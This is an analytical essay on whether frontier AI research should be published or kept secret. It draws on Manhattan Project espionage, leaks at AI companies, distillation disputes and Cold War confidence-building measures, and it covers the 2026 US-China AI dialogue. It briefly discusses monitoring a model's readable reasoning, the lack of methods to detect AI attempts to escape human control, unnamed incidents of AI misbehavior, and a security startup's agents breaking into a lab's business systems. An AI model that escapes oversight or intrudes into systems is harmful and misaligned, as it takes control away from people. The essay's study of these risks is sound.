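Ajeya Cotra has worked at METR, an outside organization that evaluates frontier models. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's work on a report about the risk of losing control of AI, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered a questionnaire. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of it. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many points that the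 small group had missed.

In September, after several incidents of AI misbehavior, Cotra added in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to check companies against, and Cotra thinks nobody can develop one from judgments that are kept private.

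This is good evidence that outsiders know too little today, but weaker evidence for publishing everything, because evaluators with broad access and the freedom to discuss their findings would solve much of the problem. Cotra regards a more limited system built on such evaluators as second best, but expects that the world will probably have to accept it.

Publication would also let many more people work on safety. Most researchers who could do this work are outside the leading companies and cannot study the newest models closely. Under total transparency they could buy computing time and see the results of everyone else's experiments.

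### Competition between companies

Many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor it. A company may still work on models that reason in unreadable internal numbers because it fears that a competitor will do so first. The AI Futures Project argues that public research would remove this fear. Each company could see that nobody else was trying, and would know that competitors would copy any breakthrough at once.

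Readers doubted that the incentive would disappear. A company that invents a method can use it before others understand it, and publishing attracts talented researchers. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found the point about researchers compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

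Another reader expected companies to invest less in research that everyone can copy, or to switch to methods that are useless without their own data or hardware. The authors would welcome both changes because they want progress to come mainly from more chips, which governments can count, and because a secret project would find such company-specific methods harder to use.

### Who would hold power

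The AI Futures Project also wants to keep a few companies or one government from controlling the best AI. Publishing methods would help companies in many countries catch up and let people see whether a regulator was favoring its friends.

The plan's verification rules partly work against this aim. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a post critical of the plan, points out that governments would have physical access to the traffic of nearly all AI systems. By its account, the plan guarantees full privacy only for models running on the equivalent of up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while up to 100 billion, a million times as many, could run without that guarantee. A co-author of the scenario replied that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share.

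The authors concede two further drawbacks of total transparency. Companies that cannot keep their results private may avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehavior. The leading companies and much of the US government would also probably oppose the idea because, as Cotra explains, it would nearly wipe out some extremely valuable trade secrets and give up a large part of the American lead over China.

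Perhaps for this reason, the authors do not insist on total transparency. Cotra had called it the plan's "beating heart", but in a discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one author wrote that it was "NOT a load bearing part" of Plan A and that filtered transparency would also fit. If that author is right, a US-China slowdown does not require either country to publish its methods.

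### Covert projects or poor regulation

The choice between the regimes depends mainly on whether secret AI projects or badly designed rules are the greater danger. Publishing more research helps secret projects, but it also helps regulators. The AI Futures Project considers badly designed rules the greater danger.

The main argument is that a secret project would have few chips. In the scenario, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and half are used for AI research, so the open projects have 200 times as much computing power for research. But *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) reports that its authors had different intuitions about covert projects, and it acknowledges "substantial uncertainty". They estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's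 *Introducing Plan A*. If the remaining 1.5 percent came to three million H100s and one government had them all, its covert project would have six times as many as the scenario assumes.

Leaked methods can make up for missing chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given result halved about every eight months. At that pace, better algorithms would offset a 200-fold shortage of computing in about five years. Suppose a covert project discovers nothing itself, and leaks pass on 67 percent of each improvement under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. It would then need about 8, 11 or 36 years, respectively, before it could train what all the open projects together could have trained at the start. The open projects would be further ahead by then,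 but the covert one might already be dangerous.

By this rough calculation, regulators who slowed algorithmic progress by 30 percent would gain three years, the same as a switch from total to filtered transparency. If publishing the research helped them do that, the time gained would make up for the extra leaks. To match algorithmic security, they would have to slow progress by almost 80 percent, which is a lot to expect. The case for total transparency over algorithmic security therefore depends heavily on the paper's other premise, that keeping methods from a determined state is incredibly difficult.

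It is far from certain that publication would make regulators that much more effective. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new dataset. Academics notice that the company's model has become smarter and write to the American regulator, whose 200 staff are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time anyone acts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress more than twofold. A twofold slowdown would be more than enough to make up the three years, but much of it would come from bureaucracy that would exist even without publication.

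Even well-informed governments may disagree about what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release, which American regulators want to ban and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, although either side could cripple the other's economy if talks failed. One of the scenario's writers replied that even an unstructured arrangement would be better than today's, and invited proposals for a better one. That may be true, but the argument for publication still has a gap, because public evidence will not settle a dispute between governments that want different things.

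### Publication is hard to undo

A government can publish later what it keeps secret today, but it cannot take back what it has published. One reader of the scenario concluded that people unsure about the right policy should avoid total transparency. The AI policy writer Séb Krier objected more broadly that Plan A leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan gives the world ten more years to experiment, with all the evidence in public. This is a good answer for most of the plan, but not for publication, because a government cannot undo a mistaken release. Starting with filtered transparency would leave governments free to open up later.

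Published methods could also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Tom Davidson argued in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that companies would keep discovering methods that the governments then forbid them to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could use them all almost immediately. The number of chips would also grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the scenario's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing makes the final rush to superintelligence about five times faster. A rush that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Secrecy would not change the number of chips, so only part of this danger counts against publication.

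New methods might also improve the open Chinese models that people have already downloaded, which no government can recall. If someone discovered a cheap way to make such a model much more capable, total transparency would give the method to everyone with a copy, even if the weights of new models were guarded.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted nearly the opposite of its proposal. Only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's labs. This would be meant to slow research everywhere, not to keep an advantage over China. Another reader asked what would happen if those labs discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know about it, and each could use it in secret.

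Filtered transparency has the same weakness, because its auditors work for the American and Chinese governments, the two best able to run a covert project. It would hide new methods from the public and smaller states more reliably than from those two governments.

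## Whether secrecy preserves a lead

Aschenbrenner would classify frontier research because he thinks a government could keep it from China. The AI Futures Project would publish it, partly because it doubts that anyone could keep it secret. A state that discloses its research loses little if the secrets would have leaked anyway, but it could lose most of its lead if they would have held.

Suppose a new training method would move a rival forward by six months, and the rival has a 70 percent chance of soon stealing it or working it out alone. Publishing the method would then shorten its owner's lead by just under two months on average (30 percent of six months). If the rival's chance were only 10 percent, publishing would shorten the lead by more than five months. Nobody knows the actual chance. It probably differs between model weights, algorithmic secrets and the mere knowledge that something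 works, because they leak by different routes.

### How each kind of secret gets out

Nobody can memorize a file of model weights, so a thief has to copy it from one of the few systems that hold it, and a company can guard those systems. In 2026 Anthropic cut the number of people with standing access to them and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. In two well-known leaks, the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models.

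Outsiders can also use a model without having its weights. In April, Fortune (2026) described a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, although Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating. A developer can shut off such access once it finds out, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

Researchers take methods with them when they leave. The AI Futures Project guesses that 14 percent of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers could not leave the site. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what atomic spying might teach AI policy, argues that simple, abstract ideas are the easiest to pass on. A spy would find it much harder to convey a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. A competitor that hires the researcher gets both the ideas and that judgment.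 The Soviet Union did not fully trust the spies it brought home from America, which limited their usefulness, but an AI company can put a competitor's former scientist in charge of a team.

Rivals usually learn that something works when the product goes on sale. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the reasoning and the training method, but published charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with open weights. Secrecy itself can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

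### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. These included methods of separating uranium isotopes, designs for the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and the design of the plutonium bomb. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, supplied the bomb design separately, which helped convince Soviet scientists that it was not American disinformation.

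The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway wrote that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. If so, spying saved it two or three years and shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* accepts the estimate as plausible but calls it a subjective guess. The Soviet Union did test a bomb of its own design in 1951, but its scientists had by then learned a lot from building the copy.

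Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted everything they received. He concedes that spying "surely saved much uncertainty". Checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, so spying probably saved some time.

The theft also undermined the American policy of buying up uranium ore. The United States and its allies had acquired most of the world's high-quality ore, and making a uranium bomb from what was left would have been slow and expensive. The stolen design let the Soviet Union use plutonium, which it could produce from poor ore. Leaked training methods could weaken American controls on chip exports in the same way.

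Security at the Manhattan Project was far stricter than at any AI company today. It kept secrets from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, a wartime ally that many scientists admired. Its director, General Leslie Groves, worried more about Congress finding out what the project cost, and the job of catching spies was split between the FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other. China lacks the Soviet Union's appeal to foreign idealists, but national loyalty and money could still motivate a spy. Suspicion based on nationality can backfire, however. The United States deported the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven spying allegations, and he went on to build missiles for China.

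### The Smyth Report

On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, a detailed official history of the atomic bomb project. Officials thought citizens of a democracy should know about such an important matter. They also wanted to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss, and they expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents easily anyway.

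The report left out the most advanced technical details, which Groves considered the real secrets. His critics said that a general outline of the American program would save a rival time. Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet officials used the report as a guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers.

This history gives a reason to doubt that disclosure does little harm when secrets leak anyway. Soviet engineers learned from the published outline which problems mattered, and stolen documents gave them some of the answers, so each source made the other more useful. Similarly, a government unsure whether a stolen AI training method works could learn that it does from its rival's published test results.

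### Three cases at American AI companies

In March 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced four charges of trade-secret theft against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer (*Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). It accused him of taking confidential AI information while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. A later indictment added charges of economic espionage and alleged that he took more than 1,000 files over about a year. The files described the chips, systems and software in the data centers where Google trains its models. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

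Ding's files were more like the designs for the Oak Ridge plant than the plans for the bomb. They would have helped someone build a large computing cluster, but they contained no finished model. Google discovered the main theft only months after it ended. The verdict does not establish how much time the files saved anyone, or whether a Chinese developer ever used them.

There is much less evidence in the second case. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room, and on October 9 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the person had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up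 to five years in prison. The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

In October the director of national intelligence cited the arrest as a reason to win the "super intelligence race". By late November the espionage theory looked weaker. A judge released the engineer on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The same judge had earlier been troubled by the Saudi consulate's offer to pay any bail the court set. The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the engineer had stolen trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, and the trial is due to start in January, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

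Someone put a recorder where OpenAI's executives talk, whatever the engineer intended. Participants in RAND's workshop had warned about leaks through overheard conversations, which even good protection for weights does not prevent.

In the third case, which involved no spies, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other firms' software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post story. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen limited information about IT, sales and human resources. It said that weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe, that it had blocked the access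 the same day, and that Cathedral was exaggerating the importance of its findings for national security.

Both accounts can be true. The agents did not get close to the weights, which suggests that Anthropic keeps the weights well separated from its office software. But people at many companies also discuss research in meetings and internal messages, and a state agency would have had more than 12 hours and no reason to report what it found.

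None of these cases shows that a rival state has stolen a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no state has, because a successful theft can stay hidden for years. American and British intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, and the public did not learn about Hall until 1995.

### Training on a rival's answers

American companies and officials complain most often about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The White House's science adviser made a similar accusation in April, as the House Homeland Security Committee did in November.

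China's foreign ministry called the April accusation groundless. DeepSeek had been more specific when it told reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's underlying model had trained on web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models. Defenders of Chinese developers point out that American companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking.

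DeepSeek's own work suggests that far fewer than sixteen million exchanges can matter, even though a model's basic training uses trillions of words. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, one-twentieth of Anthropic's figure. Most of the examples were generated with R1, and one of the models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

Logs of fraudulent accounts are good evidence that someone collected the answers, though only Anthropic can inspect all the logs. They don't show how much the answers improved any particular Chinese model. Distillation works only on models a follower can use, so a developer that relied entirely on it would stay behind the models American companies keep to themselves.

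### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by asking how long a follower takes to match a score that the leader has already reached.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models with the best models overall | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese models with the best American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
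| US government testing center, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months |
| Anthropic's chief executive, November 2026 | Chinese models with American ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The first two estimates are old for this field. All the comparisons depend on which tests the researchers choose, and a developer can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. Comparisons of public models also leave out models the leaders haven't released. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a Chinese developer that matches it seven months after release is 11 months behind.

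These estimates give no clear sign that the gap widened after the leading American labs stopped publishing their main advances, as it should have if publication had been what kept Chinese developers close. The methods may have leaked, or Chinese researchers may have found them independently or learned enough from the papers that universities and other Chinese companies still publish. Chinese developers have also grown in size and experience, which could have hidden a benefit from American secrecy.

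R1 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had published R1's reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. It could also see from OpenAI's charts that this line of research was working. The four-month gap between o1-preview and R1 is compatible with all of this.

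### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation would leave different traces, and secrecy would help against only some of them.

| How the follower caught up | What investigators would expect to find | Whether secrecy about research would help |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of code or methods | Unpublished details repeated exactly, including arbitrary choices and mistakes, with few failed experiments beforehand | Yes, if it stops the thief |
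| Hiring | Progress in a particular area soon after a specialist arrives | Only with limits on changing jobs |
| Distillation | Suspicious account activity, the stronger model's phrases and errors, and slower progress once access ends | No, as long as customers can use the model |
| Published work | Unconnected developers in several countries adopt a method soon after a paper appears | Yes, for work that is still being published |
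| Independent discovery | Dated experiments that lead to the method, often by a different path | No |

The best evidence of whether a follower stole from the leader would be the follower's experiment records, which it wants to keep secret. A Chinese company, for example, would have to show its research to Americans to prove it had stolen nothing.

Developers could use their own records to estimate whether rivals catch up through leaks or independent discovery. A company could record the date of each important unpublished discovery and how many employees knew about it, then watch for signs of the same method in rivals' models. If methods known to 500 people turned up elsewhere much sooner than equally difficult ones known to 20, leaks would be the likely reason. If there was no difference, rivals were probably making the discoveries themselves. Companies may already have enough data for this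 comparison, but if they published the result, thieves would learn how well they were doing.

### What a few months are worth

The nuclear record and the present gaps in AI capability both suggest that secrecy delays a capable rival but does not stop it. For AI, the delay may be a few months. In an ordinary technology race, a government might reasonably give up that lead to make its rival less frightened.

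A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI began to do most AI research. Suppose a developer's research goes ten times as fast once it reaches this point. A rival that gets there six months later would then be five years behind, measured at today's rate of progress. If secrecy stretched the gap to nine months, the rival would be seven and a half years behind, and the leader could use the extra two and a half years of progress for safety work or for military advantage. The speed-up would be smaller if research depended more on chips than on ideas.

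Stalin's behavior suggests that modest delays can matter even without such a speed-up. He refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* infers that without spying the Korean War might have come later or not at all. We can't be sure, since Stalin had other reasons to agree, but a two-year delay would have left him without a bomb when he made the decision.

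The same calculation shows that the advantage is fragile. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of the weights of a model that can do AI research on its own. That theft would cut the six-month gap to almost nothing, however well the leader had kept its methods secret until then. Those weights are the most valuable secret and the easiest to confine. Methods are harder to keep secret, and the system's existence would be very hard to hide once its owner began to act on the results. A state would therefore give up the most by disclosing weights. Disclosing methods would give up an uncertain number of months, and telling a rival that the system exists would probably give up the least, although even that could start a race to copy or steal it.

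Getting caught spying can also make cooperation harder. In 1946 the discovery that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed atomic secrets to Moscow may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. Better security could therefore help two governments cooperate, because neither would have to wonder whether the other was using the talks as cover for theft.

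## What confidence-building measures have achieved, from Helsinki to the 2026 US-China channel

The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War, but they also agreed to warn each other before launching long-range missiles or holding large military exercises. Such promises lasted longest when keeping them required little sacrifice and each side could check for itself whether the other had complied.

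### Collisions at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and captains sometimes steered toward a rival ship to make it turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Either government could have mistaken one of these accidents for an attack.

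The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It forbade crews to aim guns at the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and it introduced signals for crews to tell nearby ships what they were about to do. Each navy also had to warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from both navies met privately every year to review the latest incidents.

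Neither navy had to reveal where its ships were going or what weapons they carried, and the agreement put almost no limits on submerged submarines. By a commonly cited estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year under the agreement. In 1985, after years of bad relations between the two countries, the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said the frequency of incidents was "way down".

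### Notice of army exercises

In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European country signed the Helsinki Final Act. Among other things, they promised to announce large army exercises, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion or use one to hide it. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made the rules much stricter.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
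|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Voluntary | Politically binding |
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the western border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in any country, with no right of refusal |

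A notice gave an exercise's purpose, dates, area and number of troops. Governments did not have to disclose their war plans or how well their weapons worked, and they could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites.

The Helsinki rules failed an important test in September 1981. The Soviet Union held Zapad-81, an exercise with about 100,000 troops, while the Solidarity movement was challenging the communist government in neighboring Poland. Moscow announced the exercise on time but left out its name and the number of troops. The US government called this a violation but could do little more than complain.

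The Soviet Union had long dismissed inspection as a cover for spying. It changed its position under Mikhail Gorbachev, and in August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Countries carried out roughly 20 inspections in the first two years of the Stockholm rules.

The Vienna Document replaced those rules in 1990 and later lowered the thresholds. Russia learned to work around it by holding many large exercises that tested troops' readiness without warning, since these needed no advance notice. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for another Zapad exercise, just under the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments thought the real number was several times higher.

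In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces massing on its border. Russia did not answer and invaded less than two weeks later. No explanation could have reassured Ukraine, because it had understood the threat correctly. But Russia's silence was useful evidence for any government that still thought the troops were there for an exercise.

### Missile launches and warhead counts

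Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. They give the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area, but do not have to explain what the missile carries or what the test is for. They send the notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals that are staffed around the clock. Each side can check the other's notices with its own radars and satellites.

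A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, whose aides opened the case used to authorize a nuclear strike. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a center in Moscow where their officers would share missile-warning data side by side, but it never opened.

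New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, went beyond confidence-building because it capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. Twice a year the two countries exchanged figures for their missiles, bombers and launchers, and they told each other when these moved. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

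By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices, nearly six a day, and had carried out 328 inspections. The treaty allowed 36 inspections a year between them, and they used nearly all of these until the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. Inspections never resumed. Russia refused an American request to inspect in 2022, during the war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

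When Moscow suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Warning a rival about a missile test protects the country conducting it, whatever else the two disagree about, while letting the rival's officers into missile bases requires more goodwill.

### The end of Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Khrushchev rejected this as espionage. A treaty based on the idea took effect in 2002 and had 34 members, which flew more than 1,500 missions over one another. Officers from the host country flew on the aircraft, the treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be, and any member could buy copies of them.

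The Open Skies Treaty broke down over limits on where observation aircraft could fly. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. In 2019 it refused to let a flight pass over a large military exercise. The United States also limited Russian flights, including over Hawaii. American officials complained that Russia was using its flights to photograph infrastructure it might attack. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021.

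The United States lost little by leaving the Open Skies Treaty because its own satellites took better pictures. Smaller allies lost more, because the treaty's flights had given them images they could show in public without revealing a secret source. A measure that mainly helps third countries depends on the two rivals' willingness to continue it.

### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Its members agreed in 1986 to submit yearly declarations and expanded them in 1991. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks and any past weapons work.

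Only about 70 of some 165 members sent a declaration in 2010, rising to roughly half of members by the early 2020s. Many governments let only other members read their declarations, and no international body is responsible for checking whether they are complete or true.

Meanwhile the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Soviet declarations, which began in 1987, omitted the program, and Russia acknowledged it only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States also left work out of its declarations. In 2001 The New York Times revealed unreported secret biodefense projects, including one that built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists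 could do the same.

Two attempts to add checks failed. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits stopped after a few years, largely because of disputes over access, and outsiders have never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for all members of the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would endanger biodefense and company secrets and would be unlikely to catch violators.

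This precedent resembles AI more closely than the military ones do. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, companies do much of the work, and satellite images cannot show what happens inside. False declarations may have been worse than none, because they let the Soviet Union appear to comply.

### Whether the measures caused the calm

Governments sign confidence-building agreements mostly when relations are already improving. The Incidents at Sea Agreement came during détente, and the Stockholm rules came in Gorbachev's second year in power. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved by 1991. Europe would probably have become calmer in those years even if governments had not given each other advance notice of military exercises.

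Serious crises are also too rare to provide much evidence of whether a measure works. Suppose two rivals have a dangerous misunderstanding once every ten years on average, and a new measure would halve that rate. If such events happen at random, the chance of ten quiet years is about 37 percent without the measure and 61 percent with it. A quiet decade is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the measure works as if it does nothing.

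The evidence is better for the naval agreement because incidents at sea were so frequent that luck could not easily explain their fall from more than 100 a year to about 40. The navies might have become more careful anyway, but submarines offer a rough comparison because the agreement hardly covered them when submerged. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine came up under the American carrier Kitty Hawk, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993, after the Cold War had ended. The comparison is imperfect because submarines, unlike surface ships, hide from each other, but it suggests that the rules helped where they applied.

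The two governments could judge an AI incident channel in the same way if they used it for fairly small events. If they reserved it for catastrophes, they might not know for decades whether it worked.

### American and Chinese hotlines before 2026

Washington and Beijing set up a presidential hotline and regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, but these did little good in the crises that followed. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and American diplomats again struggled to find anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. A call during the 2023 balloon crisis also went unanswered. China has also used the channels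 to show displeasure, suspending the maritime talks for more than a year after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in August 2022.

Chinese officials have compared safety agreements of this kind to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. They argue that American ships and planes should not be operating so close to China, and that rules making this safer only encourage it. Beijing does see a use for advance notice when its own actions create the risk. In September 2024 it told the United States that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific.

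The two governments first held official talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed on no further steps there, although the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons followed that November. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the choice of delegates. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Neither group had the ability to evaluate a frontier model or any authority over one.

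MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, thought the Americans had sent technical experts and the Chinese had not. On either account, at least one country sent nobody with both technical knowledge and authority.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted some weeks later that Washington had still issued no matching statement. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the summit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu observed in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine for the whole relationship.

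In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency would take place before Xi's visit to Washington. Relations over AI then worsened. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

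Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (quoted by Lonergan), but Bessent did not explain how the notices would work. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

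Xi's state visit followed a few days later. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a two-way communication channel for incidents. Their announcements were almost identical but differed on what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It named the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's foreign ministry, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

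The Chinese document also promises that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Two days after the Chinese announcement, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

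### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Americans should have no illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide. China's September summary had not mentioned testing. The American government was offering to discuss how it tests models but had not published its own framework for reviewing them.

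On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also applied to chips in data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

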